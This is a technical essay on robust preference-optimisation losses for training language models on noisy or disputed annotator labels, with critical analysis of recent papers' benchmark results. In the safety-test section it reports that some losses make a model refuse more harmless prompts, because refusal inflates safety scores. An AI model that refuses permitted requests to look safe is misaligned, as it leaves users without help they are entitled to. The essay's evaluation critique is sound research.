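Checking a doubtful label against a known answer works only if there is one, as there is for a maths problem. There is no right length for a reply to someone asking whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, so two careful annotators can label a pair of replies in opposite ways without either making a mistake. If the model has learned the more common taste, the other annotator's label has a high loss, just as a flipped label would.

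Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the DORM team) found many cases like this one in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual annotations for two datasets that had been public only in merged form. Annotators took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and on 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers left out pairs on which everyone declared a tie or had only a slight preference.

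They then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which one annotator may notice and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than annotator error. But the samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. If someone misclicked on a pair whose responses differed in length, the resulting disagreement would look like one about length.

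### One percentage, several explanations

Suppose 70% of the labels for a comparison favour response A. If chance flips labels at a rate ε, the recorded share is ε + (1 − 2ε) × the true share. That is one equation with two unknowns, and many combinations satisfy it:

- Everyone prefers A, and 30% of the labels are flipped.
- 75% of people prefer A, and 10% of the labels are flipped (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70).
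- 70% of people prefer A, and no labels are flipped.

Collecting more labels would not distinguish the three cases, because all of them produce 70%. A developer who uses rDPO chooses between them by setting ε, and so decides how much of the disagreement counts as error. With ε set to 0.3, 0.1 or 0, the model learns a preference of 100%, 75% or 70%, respectively.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a more general version. They describe a comparison by its average preference, how much people persistently differ, and how often someone with no preference is forced to choose. Anonymous A-or-B labels determine only the average. If 70% of the labels favour A, up to 60% of all labels could be random choices by people with no preference, if the other 40% all favour A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related result by Chidambaram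 and colleagues, who studied DPO on groups with different preferences and argued for richer feedback than binary labels.

### What breaks the tie

Asking the same annotators again helps show whether their disagreement is noise. The table assumes that each annotator has either a firm preference or none, and that any flips and coin tosses are independent each time.

| What lies behind the 70% | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would choose "no preference" if allowed |
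|---|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, 30% flipped | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 75% prefer A, 10% flipped | 42% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% prefer A, none flipped | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% prefer A, 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

People disagree with each other at the same rate in every row, but the rate at which they disagree with their own earlier labels varies. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates is exactly half the persistent disagreement, which they measure as the variance between people's average answers. Repeated labels can distinguish these four cases, but not all cases. If 52% of people preferred A, 12% preferred B and 36% had no preference, the two rates would be 42% and 18%, the same as in the second row. Adding a "no preference" option would distinguish the two.

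The repeated judgments have to be independent, though. An annotator who remembers their first answer may give it again, which makes a careless choice look like a firm preference.

Knowing who gave each label can provide similar evidence without repeats. Suppose the same people label two comparisons that each pair a short answer with a long one, and 30% of the labels in each favour the short one. If those labels are random flips, 9% of people will choose the short answer both times, compared with 30% if the labels reflect a consistent preference.

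Neither method detects a consistent mistake. An annotator who is always misled by long, confident proofs will be as consistent as one who really prefers long answers. To catch such mistakes, developers need trusted pairs, for which they already know the right answer. If annotators get 10% of the trusted pairs wrong, the 75% explanation becomes the most plausible, provided they make mistakes equally often on the other pairs. Their error rate may differ between the two sets if errors depend on length or topic.

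Collecting enough evidence for every comparison would be expensive. Saravanan and colleagues consider a developer who must decide whether to treat a disagreement as noise, personalise the model or ask for more information. If the true values lie 0.1 from the thresholds for these choices, their worst-case bound requires about 15,000 repeated labels and 61,000 ordinary ones for a single comparison to guarantee a 95% chance of deciding correctly. In their simulations, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each richer kind were enough, but the cases lay further from the thresholds and the data followed their assumed model exactly. With only one label per pair, a developer would have to pool similar comparisons.

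### A sincere 60/40 split

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, and 60% of people prefer A while 40% prefer B. The middle column of the next table shows the preference a flexible model with unlimited labels would learn under each global rule. For rDPO, this is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6.

The last column shows how often the model would write B when it writes either A or B, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes both equally often. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of A over B, so the model's odds of writing A instead of B are the learned preference odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 here.

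| Rule | Learned preference for A | How often the model writes B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 1.7% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 56% | 8% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 67% | 0.1% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 69% | 0.03% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | 0% |

Only DPO learns the true split, but it still almost never generates B, the response that 40% of people prefer. With β = 1, it would generate B 40% of the time, so the small β causes most of the reduction in B's share of the output. rDPO and Dr. DPO reduce that share further. Conservative DPO generates B more often than the other methods because it underestimates the majority's preference.

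The last row would be the ideal result if the 40% of labels for B were all mistakes, and rDPO would be exactly right if a fifth of the labels had been flipped, but the labels would be the same in both cases.

It also matters whether the same people are always outvoted. If different people make up the 40% on each question, each person is outvoted only some of the time. If the same group prefers B on every question, the model is almost always wrong for them. That group can also make up a larger share of users than of annotators, in which case the 60/40 split understates how many users prefer B. Global rules can't correct for any of this, because they use no information about who supplied a label.

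### RE-PO: a reliability score for each annotator

*RE-PO*, short for Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; final version at ICLR 2026), does use that information. It assumes that every pair has one noise-free preference, which each annotator k reports correctly with probability η_k, the annotator's reliability. The method treats each label's correctness as a hidden variable and estimates it during training.

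Training starts with every reliability at 0.9 and repeats the following steps for each batch:

1. Estimate the probability w that each label is correct. If the current model gives the label a probability p = σ(s), then w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. Update the language model with the loss w ℓ(s) + (1 − w) ℓ(−s), which mixes the DPO losses for the recorded label and its reverse.
3. Move each annotator's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch.

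The update coefficient is w − p. For a pair with a margin of −2, p is 0.12. If its annotator has a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.55 and the coefficient is 0.43. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.17 and the coefficient is 0.05. RE-PO can therefore give the hard correct pair more weight than the flipped pair with the same margin, if a more reliable annotator labelled the hard one. If the same annotator labelled both, they get the same weight.

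Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones, but only if the language model already predicts the noise-free preferences perfectly. In practice, they start from models already trained to follow instructions and acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look right.

The main RE-PO experiments used preference data built on UltraFeedback prompts. The data had no annotator identities, so all labels were treated as the work of one annotator. In that setting, RE-PO is itself a global rule. It uses the same coefficient as the noisy-label likelihood that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered but did not adopt, except that RE-PO estimates ε during training. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

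| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled (%) | Mistral-7B, raw (%) | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled (%) | Llama-3-8B, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 28.6 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 42.6 |
| rDPO | 28.1 | 29.1 | 37.3 | 35.4 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 33.0 | 44.1 | 46.2 |

RE-PO also improved three other preference losses on both models, though label smoothing had a higher length-controlled win rate in two of those six cases. The seven-point gain for Mistral-7B came with a starting reliability of 0.9. At 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the length-controlled win rate was about 31%, less than three points above DPO.

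The researchers then trained on MultiPref, where they could estimate a reliability for each of 227 annotators. RE-PO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, at 31.8% versus 28.8% for Mistral-7B and 41.1% versus 36.7% for Llama-3-8B, and a second AI judge found gains of a similar size. But the experiment had no RE-PO version with a single shared reliability, so it doesn't show how much the annotator identities contributed.

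### Careless or dissenting?

RE-PO can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with different tastes if both disagree with the majority equally often. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to whichever response most people prefer. One annotator shares the majority's tastes but makes random mistakes, while another consistently prefers brief answers. Both label against the majority on 30% of pairs.

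RE-PO sets an annotator's reliability, η, to the value that best explains how often the annotator agrees with the model. Here 0.9η + 0.1(1 − η) must equal 0.7, so η is 0.75 for both annotators. Each of their labels against the majority then has a coefficient of 0.15, compared with 0.90 under DPO. The second annotator's labels follow a clear pattern, which the reliability score loses by averaging over them.

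An annotator who dissents more often, labelling against the majority on two thirds of pairs, gets a reliability of about 0.29. On a new topic, where the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the coefficient for this annotator's labels is −0.21, so RE-PO trains the model towards the response the annotator rejected, even if most people would have agreed with the annotator on that topic.

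Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO's reliability estimates only against random errors. They used GPT-4o's labels as the truth, made copies of a dataset, and added a different amount of noise to each. The estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities, but the experiment included no annotators with consistent tastes of their own.

On MultiPref, most annotators had reliability scores close to 1, but a group with much lower scores appeared for both models and every starting value the researchers tried. The researchers call these annotators noisy, but describe their labels as systematically inconsistent with the model's preferences, which could also be true of people who sincerely disagreed. Some of the low-confidence labels they print from the UltraFeedback experiments are plainly wrong. In one, the prompt asked for a single number, and the chosen response gave the right number followed by a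 long series of exercises the prompt hadn't requested. But MultiPref's annotators often disagreed about style, so its low scorers probably include people with different preferences as well as careless ones.

Information about annotators' groups can help separate real disagreement from noise. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) allow each group to have its own correct label for an item, while any annotator may sometimes answer at random. They simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels per item. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that, like RE-PO, assumes one correct answer per item. But NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input and counts dissent within a group as error. The simulated items had simple binary labels, so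 the result may not carry over to preference pairs.

MultiPref could support a more direct test. Each pair has four labels, so researchers could check whether annotators with low RE-PO reliability scores depart from the majority on the same pairs and in the same direction. Annotators who share a taste would do so much more often than careless ones. The researchers could then ask the low-scoring annotators to repeat some comparisons and to label some trusted pairs. Those who made the same choices again and labeled the trusted pairs correctly would be dissenters, and their low reliability scores would be wrong.

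### One standard or a range of preferences

Whether the dissenters' labels should count depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. Some developers want a single standard. They may write rules about medical advice or dangerous requests and hire annotators to apply them. A label that breaks those rules is then an error, even if it is sincere. The model also often has no information about who is asking, so it needs an answer that suits people in general. On this view, it makes sense for RE-PO to reduce the weight of dissenting labels. Its weakness is that it has no access to the written rules and infers the standard from the model and the labels, so a widespread misunderstanding of the rules could become the standard.

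The alternative is to treat the labels as a sample of what a population wants. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when the task calls on people's beliefs and experience. For the necklace question, removing the minority's labels would remove accurate information about what people want. But knowing the range of preferences doesn't settle how one model should respond. With a 60/40 split, a model that always writes A gives 60% of people what they prefer, while one that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

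One option is to train several models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes EM-DPO, which estimates the types of preference in a population and trains a policy for each. Its companion, MinMax-DPO, picks a single policy that minimizes the worst-off group's regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the one that would suit that group best.

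Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also want a single model, but one that maximises the average reward over all types of user. They prove that anonymous labels aren't enough to determine which response has the highest average reward, because they don't record how strongly each type prefers one response to another.

In their example, three types of reader are equally common. The first strongly prefers long summaries, the second strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones.

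| Summary | Reward, first type | Reward, second type | Reward, third type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward. But if each type of annotator labels according to the Bradley-Terry model, 50.3% of labels favour medium over short, and the same share favour medium over long, so DPO ranks medium first. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 would turn this small majority into a certain preference for medium, even though no labels are wrong.

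If one reader of each type labels every pair, the developer can recover the average from the unanimous panels. A type that assigns a reward difference d prefers the first response with odds of e^d. If the labels are independent, the odds that a unanimous panel prefers the first response are the product of the three types' odds, which is e raised to the sum of their differences. For short against medium, the differences are −1, 3 and −1, which add up to 1, so the odds are 2.7 to 1 and 73% of unanimous panels favour the short summary.

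Only about 9% of panels would be unanimous, though, so each usable comparison would require around 32 labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any loss of this kind that is guaranteed to find the best policy must ignore every panel whose members disagree.

A less demanding method requires only knowing that two labels came from the same person. This is enough to estimate how much reward differences vary between people and to approximately correct the DPO loss. In a small simulation with three types, DPO favoured a compromise, while the corrected loss favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

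The average reward is also biased, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward difference from how consistently someone chooses. A person who always prefers the same formatting can therefore outweigh one whose choices about a medical risk are less consistent.

In a larger experiment, the researchers relabelled HH-RLHF for three invented types of user, who preferred long, short and medium text. They trained Llama-3-8B on this data and measured how often it ranked test pairs in the same order as the average reward. DPO did so 67.4% of the time with one label per pair from a random type, and 71.7% with unanimous labels and the matching loss. The researchers got unanimous labels by redrawing the three simulated votes for each pair until they agreed, which a developer paying real annotators could rarely afford. Separate reward models did much better, at 89.6% with ordinary labels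 and 93.9% with unanimous ones. The researchers suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the scores and relabelling the data before running DPO. This takes more computation but lets the developer use the labels on which people disagree.

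## Do the reported gains come from handling noise?

When a robust loss beats DPO, its developers usually credit the way it handles wrong labels. But any change to the loss also changes how far training moves the model, which could raise the score even if every label were right. If a method works by handling noise, its lead over DPO should be small on clean labels and grow as researchers flip more of them. If the lead is just as large before any labels are flipped, either the original labels were already bad or something other than noise handling produced the lead.

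Four papers from 2026 offer relevant comparisons, though each one also introduces a method of its own.

| Paper | New method | Models trained on flipped labels | Data | Flips | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CompassDPO | Pythia-2.8B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Random, 10–30% | GPT-4.1 mini, two safety classifiers |
| Cho and colleagues | PLC-DPO | Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | UltraFeedback, Nectar, ORPO-mix | Random, 5–30% | A reward model |
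| Qu and colleagues | PACMR-DPO | Llama-2-7B | TL;DR, HH-RLHF | Random, 20–40% | GPT-5.1 |
| Cho, Kim and Kim | GAPO | Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback | Random and by length, 10–40% | Held-out labels, AlpacaEval 2 |

Nearly all of these flips are random, which is the easiest case for a global rule. The exception is the length-dependent test, in which Dr. DPO performed worse than DPO.

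### A lead that was there before the flips

Liu and colleagues trained on about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety. A win means that GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen response. The attack success rate is the share of 798 test prompts for which a classifier flagged the model's response as unsafe, so lower is better. The two classifiers are MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard.

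| Loss | Win rate, no added flips (%) | Win rate, 30% flipped (%) | Attack success, MD-Judge, no added flips / 30% flipped (%) | Attack success, Nemotron, no added flips / 30% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 / 69.1 | 19.2 / 25.2 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.3 / 71.3 | 16.9 / 22.7 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 57.8 / 65.7 | 23.4 / 22.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 / 32.0 | 4.1 / 6.4 |
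| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 / 22.1 | 3.0 / 4.1 |

Most of Dr. DPO's advantage over DPO does not depend on the added noise. Dr. DPO leads by 13.2 points with no labels flipped and by 11.1 points with 30% flipped. Its lead in attack success shrinks from 40 to 37 points according to MD-Judge and grows from 15 to 19 according to Nemotron.

However, Pythia-2.8B won 40 to 41% of comparisons before preference training, and DPO on the original labels added only 3 or 4 points, so it had little gain to lose. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO kept between a quarter and two fifths of that gain, depending on the starting score used, while Dr. DPO kept about three quarters of a much larger gain. Judged by the share of its gain that it kept, Dr. DPO does look more robust, even though its win rate fell by more points.

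The usual reply is that the original labels were already noisy, so a robust loss should help before any flips. This is plausible, since an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback labels that Cho and colleagues had left unflipped, although a disagreement is not necessarily an error. If a fifth of the safety labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 30% at random would bring the total to 38% (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), nearly doubling the noise without increasing Dr. DPO's lead in win rate. This test doesn't support the reply, but it can't rule it out either, because DPO was already close to its starting score.

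CompassDPO's lead over Dr. DPO is a better sign of noise handling. The lead in win rate stays at 2 to 3 points, but the lead in attack success, measured with MD-Judge, grows from 4 to 10 points as more labels are flipped. However, when Liu and colleagues tested CompassDPO's two parts separately, the soft cap on high losses helped more than mixing in the reversed label.

### How hard each loss pushes

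The results on unflipped labels for all four models suggest another explanation.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 45.3 | 72.9 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| DPO | 44.2 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

On the three newer models, cDPO scores lower than DPO, by nearly ten points on Llama-3-8B, and rDPO scores higher. The losses rank the same way by how hard they push margins up. cDPO stops at a finite margin, DPO slows down as the margin grows, and rDPO keeps pushing however large the margin gets. If a single pass of DPO undertrained these models, a loss that pushed harder would score higher even with perfect labels.

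Dr. DPO also pushes harder, though less obviously. At β′ = 1 and equal margins, its average coefficient is never larger than DPO's, but its updates cancel each other less. Suppose 20 of 100 similar pairs are labelled the opposite way from the rest, and the model has reached a margin of 1 for the majority's choice. DPO's net push towards that choice is then 0.07 per pair, and Dr. DPO's is 0.18. At a margin of 1.39, DPO's net push reaches zero, while Dr. DPO's is still 0.14. These figures are the same whether the 20 minority labels are flips, sincere disagreements or hard cases.

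Losses that move a model further towards refusal also tend to score well on the safety metrics, because a model can usually look safe by refusing. Liu and colleagues checked for this on Llama-3.2-3B with 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The model refused more of them when trained with Dr. DPO than with CompassDPO, and more with CompassDPO than with DPO.

Some evidence suggests that the gains don't come just from moving the model further from the reference model. In the original Dr. DPO experiments on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO won more often than DPO while staying slightly closer to the reference model. Moving the model faster isn't always an advantage, either. When Cho and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, every method eventually got worse as training went on, though PLC-DPO did so later than the others. In that setting, a loss that moves the model more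 slowly can look robust simply because training ended before the model had degraded as much.

### Leads that grow with the noise

PLC-DPO shows most clearly the pattern we would expect if the gains came from handling noise. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two relatively clean datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, and compared each method with DPO trained on the same labels. A score of 50% means a tie with DPO, and each score is an average over three benchmarks.

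| Dataset | Labels flipped | PLC-DPO (%) | ROPO (%) | RE-PO (%) | Dr. DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | None added | 50.0 | 25.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Nectar | 20% | 56.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Nectar | 30% | 72.3 | 69.3 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| ORPO-mix | None added | 50.9 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| ORPO-mix | 20% | 60.5 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 69.5 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 51.9 |

PLC-DPO ties with DPO on the original labels and wins about 70% of comparisons against it when 30% of the labels are flipped. ROPO's results against DPO improve by as much when labels are flipped, but it does very badly on Nectar with the original labels. Dr. DPO improves by eight points on Nectar and hardly at all on ORPO-mix.

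A better optimiser alone does not easily explain these results, since its lead should also have appeared on the original labels. Slower training still could. If DPO's quality declines late in training on flipped labels, a method that slows training would also pull ahead as noise increased. Comparing the best checkpoint of each run would help to distinguish this effect from noise handling.

The paper's main result covers 57 comparisons across four datasets with no added label flips. These comparisons come from only ten trained models per method, each scored on three to seven benchmarks, so they amount to far fewer than 57 independent tests. γ-PO, in the table below, sets a different target margin for each preference pair.

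| Method | Mean of 57 (%) | Worst of 57 (%) | UltraFeedback mean (%) | HH-Golden mean (%) | Nectar mean (%) | ORPO-mix mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.5 | 41.2 | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
| "rDPO" | 55.5 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.3 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| γ-PO | 49.7 | 42.5 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 |
| RE-PO | 49.2 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 |
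| ROPO | 46.7 | 12.7 | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 |

The figures in the "rDPO" row may not be for robust DPO. Cho and colleagues attribute the method, in their description of the baselines, to a paper on controlling response length that uses a similar abbreviation.

Dr. DPO averages a draw with DPO here, although it led by 13 points on the safety data. PLC-DPO's average lead comes entirely from two datasets, and it also draws with DPO on the other 21 comparisons. Its largest lead, 24 points, is on HH-Golden, where the chosen and rejected responses are so different that plain DPO ranked 99% of held-out pairs correctly in the FA-DPO experiments. A dataset that predictable can't contain many random errors, so the gain is unlikely to come from handling noise. PLC-DPO also restrains margins that are already large, which may matter more on this dataset.

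The worst cases partly reflect small benchmarks. PLC-DPO's 41.2% comes from MT-Bench, whose 80 questions give a standard error of about 5.5 points, but ROPO's 12.7% is too low for chance to explain.

### Large gains from weights that barely separate the labels

Qu and colleagues sampled 800 test prompts and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's responses with those of DPO trained on the same noisy labels. Ties don't count as wins, so a method can win fewer than half of the comparisons and still win more than it loses. The table gives each method's win rate, followed in brackets by wins minus losses, both as percentages of all comparisons.

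| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH-RLHF, 20% | HH-RLHF, 30% | HH-RLHF, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.1 (−21.9) | 11.1 (−24.4) | 11.0 (−14.8) | 18.6 (−20.8) | 14.4 (−20.9) | 13.1 (−9.3) |
| rDPO | 45.4 (+32.9) | 53.6 (+41.4) | 52.4 (+41.1) | 44.5 (+25.3) | 49.9 (+32.5) | 41.4 (+22.1) |
| Dr. DPO | 55.4 (+44.4) | 60.9 (+51.8) | 49.6 (+36.5) | 60.5 (+40.1) | 60.6 (+44.0) | 39.9 (+23.6) |
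| PACMR-DPO | 61.6 (+47.6) | 61.1 (+52.6) | 61.1 (+49.5) | 65.1 (+44.9) | 74.0 (+60.8) | 40.6 (+24.0) |

cDPO is again behind DPO and rDPO ahead of it, this time with a different model, task and judge. The lowest flip rate was 20%, so the table doesn't show how much of each lead existed before the flips.

PACMR-DPO had the largest net lead throughout, but with 40% of the HH-RLHF preference labels flipped, it led Dr. DPO by less than half a point. At that noise rate, PACMR-DPO's weights for flipped and unflipped pairs were almost equal, so the weighting can't have removed much of the noise. It still finished 24 points ahead of DPO, so something else about the weighted loss must account for much of that gap.

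A second comparison points the same way. Qu and colleagues also trained the weighting network with clean preference labels instead of the consistency test. If the gains came from identifying wrong labels, this version should have done at least as well. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate was 52.8% on TL;DR and 58.9% on HH-RLHF, compared with 61.6% and 65.1% for PACMR-DPO. At higher noise rates, the two versions were within two points. Qu and colleagues suggest that their small clean set may not have represented the full range of preferences. That could explain the result, but it would mean that correct labels alone are not enough to learn good weights.

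### Mistral-7B with a fifth of the labels flipped

Cho, Kim and Kim trained a stronger model, Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a general instruction benchmark. The table also includes their results without flips where they reported them.

| Method | No added flips, length-controlled / raw (%) | 20% flipped, length-controlled / raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 / 24.9 | – |
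| SimPO | 32.1 / 34.8 | 25.1 / 24.6 |
| Dr. DPO | – | 27.4 / 23.3 |
| GAPO | 35.7 / 38.7 | 27.8 / 29.9 |

With 20% of preference labels flipped, Dr. DPO beats SimPO by 2.3 points after correcting for length and loses by 1.3 points without the correction. Neither difference isolates the effect of reweighting, because SimPO also drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by response length. The relevant comparison would be between Dr. DPO and DPO at the same flip rate, but the DPO result is missing.

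GAPO's length-controlled lead over SimPO shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.7 when the labels get worse, while its raw lead grows from 3.9 to 5.3. GAPO therefore looks more useful under noise only if the scores aren't corrected for length.

Cho, Kim and Kim included a control that many papers lack. Because GAPO's training steps are slower, they gave SimPO a second pass over the data, with no added flips. SimPO reached 33.0%, compared with 35.7% for GAPO, so extra training time explains only part of GAPO's gain.

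### The effect of the constants

A robust loss's performance can depend heavily on one constant. In the earlier example, where random flips turned a 90% preference into 74% of the labels, rDPO would learn 80% at ε = 0.1 but 98% at ε = 0.25, and at ε = 0.3 the margin would grow without limit. Dr. DPO would learn 80% at β′ = 4 but 100% at β′ = 1. The result of a comparison at a single setting therefore depends on the choice of constant as much as on the method.

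Liu and colleagues set β′ to 1 for Dr. DPO and took the other baselines' constants from the original papers, but they chose CompassDPO's constants after a sweep scored on the test split. This gives CompassDPO an advantage of unknown size, and its lead over Dr. DPO in win rate is only 1.3 to 2.5 points. The baselines may also have had the wrong constants for the higher flip rates. If rDPO used ε = 0.1 throughout, then with 30% of labels flipped it would estimate a true 90% preference as 70%, barely above plain DPO's 66%.

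PACMR-DPO depends on a confidence threshold for choosing which of the model's rankings to use. On TL;DR with 20% flips, its win rate was 61.6% at the chosen threshold of 0.60, 54.6% at 0.55 and 50.9% at 0.70. Dr. DPO scored 55.4%, higher than PACMR-DPO at either of the other two thresholds. The scores at 0.60 are the same as those in the main results, so the researchers seem to have picked the threshold using the test prompts.

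PLC-DPO looks less fragile. In 24 runs that each changed one constant, its average against DPO ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. The default setting scored 58.3%, slightly below the mean, so the headline result evidently did not depend on a lucky setting.

Tuning on clean validation labels would make all these methods look better than they would in use, since a developer with noisy training data usually has noisy validation data too. If labels are flipped uniformly at rate ε, noisy validation labels can still rank the settings correctly, because a model with accuracy a will agree with a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)a of them. But at 30% noise, a two-point gap in accuracy shrinks to 0.8 points, and detecting it takes about six times as many pairs. If label errors depend on response length, noisy validation labels can favour the setting that best learns the annotators' bias.

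### Seeds, judges and home advantage

Retraining the same method with a different random seed can change the result by more than many of the reported gains. Scores from three SimPO runs on Mistral-7B, without added flips, had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If Dr. DPO varies as much, chance could easily produce its 2.3-point lead over SimPO.

Cho and colleagues trained three DPO models with different seeds and compared all three against one of them. On Vicuna's 80 questions, the average score was 41.3%. Assuming the reference model scored 50% against itself, the other two averaged only 37%, a 13-point gap between models trained with the same method. On AlpacaEval 2, three PLC-DPO runs averaged 59.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5, against 47.6% for DPO, so that lead is probably real. ROPO's 58.1% is too close to PLC-DPO's score to tell which method is better.

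Qu and colleagues' fixed weight of σ(s) is almost the same rule as Dr. DPO, yet the two methods' win rates differed by 0.3 to 3.3 points. Methods this similar should perform about the same, so as a rough guide, gaps of that size elsewhere are weak evidence that one method is better.

The results also depend on the judge. In the safety test, MD-Judge rated 57% of DPO's responses unsafe, while Nemotron rated 19% unsafe. The two also disagree about whether cDPO is safer than DPO on the original labels. For PLC-DPO, the main judge was a reward model, which preferred PLC-DPO's responses to DPO's on 61.4% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 76.9% of Vicuna prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred them on 56.8% of 200 AlpacaEval prompts and 61.3% of Vicuna prompts. PLC-DPO still led on both, but its lead on Vicuna was less than half as large.

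In each of the four papers, the paper's own method ranks first on the main average, but methods often do less well when other researchers test them. RE-PO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate by seven points in the paper that introduced it, but averaged 48.9% against DPO when Cho and colleagues trained the same model family on UltraFeedback. Dr. DPO has done better in outside tests. It was the strongest existing method in the safety test and in most of Qu and colleagues' comparisons, but it only tied with DPO in the 57 comparisons.

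The flip tests also used small models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. A stronger model ranks responses better before preference training begins, which should help any method that relies on the margin. It may also leave less for a robust loss to fix.

### A fairer test

The most useful addition would be a dataset with corrected labels. Researchers could take pairs with checkable answers, correct every wrong label and train each method on four versions of the data: corrected labels, the original labels, corrected labels with 20% flipped at random, and corrected labels with 20% flipped according to length. The lead on corrected labels would measure the benefit unrelated to noise, and the increase in that lead on each of the other versions would measure noise handling.

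Every method, including plain DPO, should get the same number of tuning trials over the learning rate, β and any constant of its own. The researchers should choose settings on validation pairs with the same kind of noise as the training data and evaluate on the test set only once.

They would match the size of the updates by saving checkpoints throughout training and comparing the methods at equal divergence from the reference model. Matching the coefficients wouldn't be enough, because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a uniform change in gradient size.

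Dr. DPO also needs a placebo test. In each batch, researchers could compute its weights as usual, then shuffle them among the pairs before multiplying them by the ordinary DPO coefficients. The shuffled weights would have the same spread but contain no information about which labels contradict the model. If they worked as well as the real ones, the method's gains could not come from giving less weight to suspect pairs.

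With a seed-to-seed standard deviation of 1.4 points, detecting a two-point difference between two methods takes about eight runs of each. Detecting a two-point change in one method's lead over the other between clean and noisy labels takes about fifteen runs for every combination of method and dataset. Human raters should score a sample of the responses, and a safety test should count refusals of harmless prompts as well as unsafe answers. Ideally, a team that didn't invent any of the methods would run the whole comparison.

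If Dr. DPO's lead over DPO disappeared once DPO's β and learning rate were well tuned, developers could get the same benefit from tuning, without a robust loss. If the lead was near zero on corrected labels and grew with random label flips at equal divergence, the noise explanation would hold for random errors. The test with length-dependent flips would show whether it also holds for structured errors.
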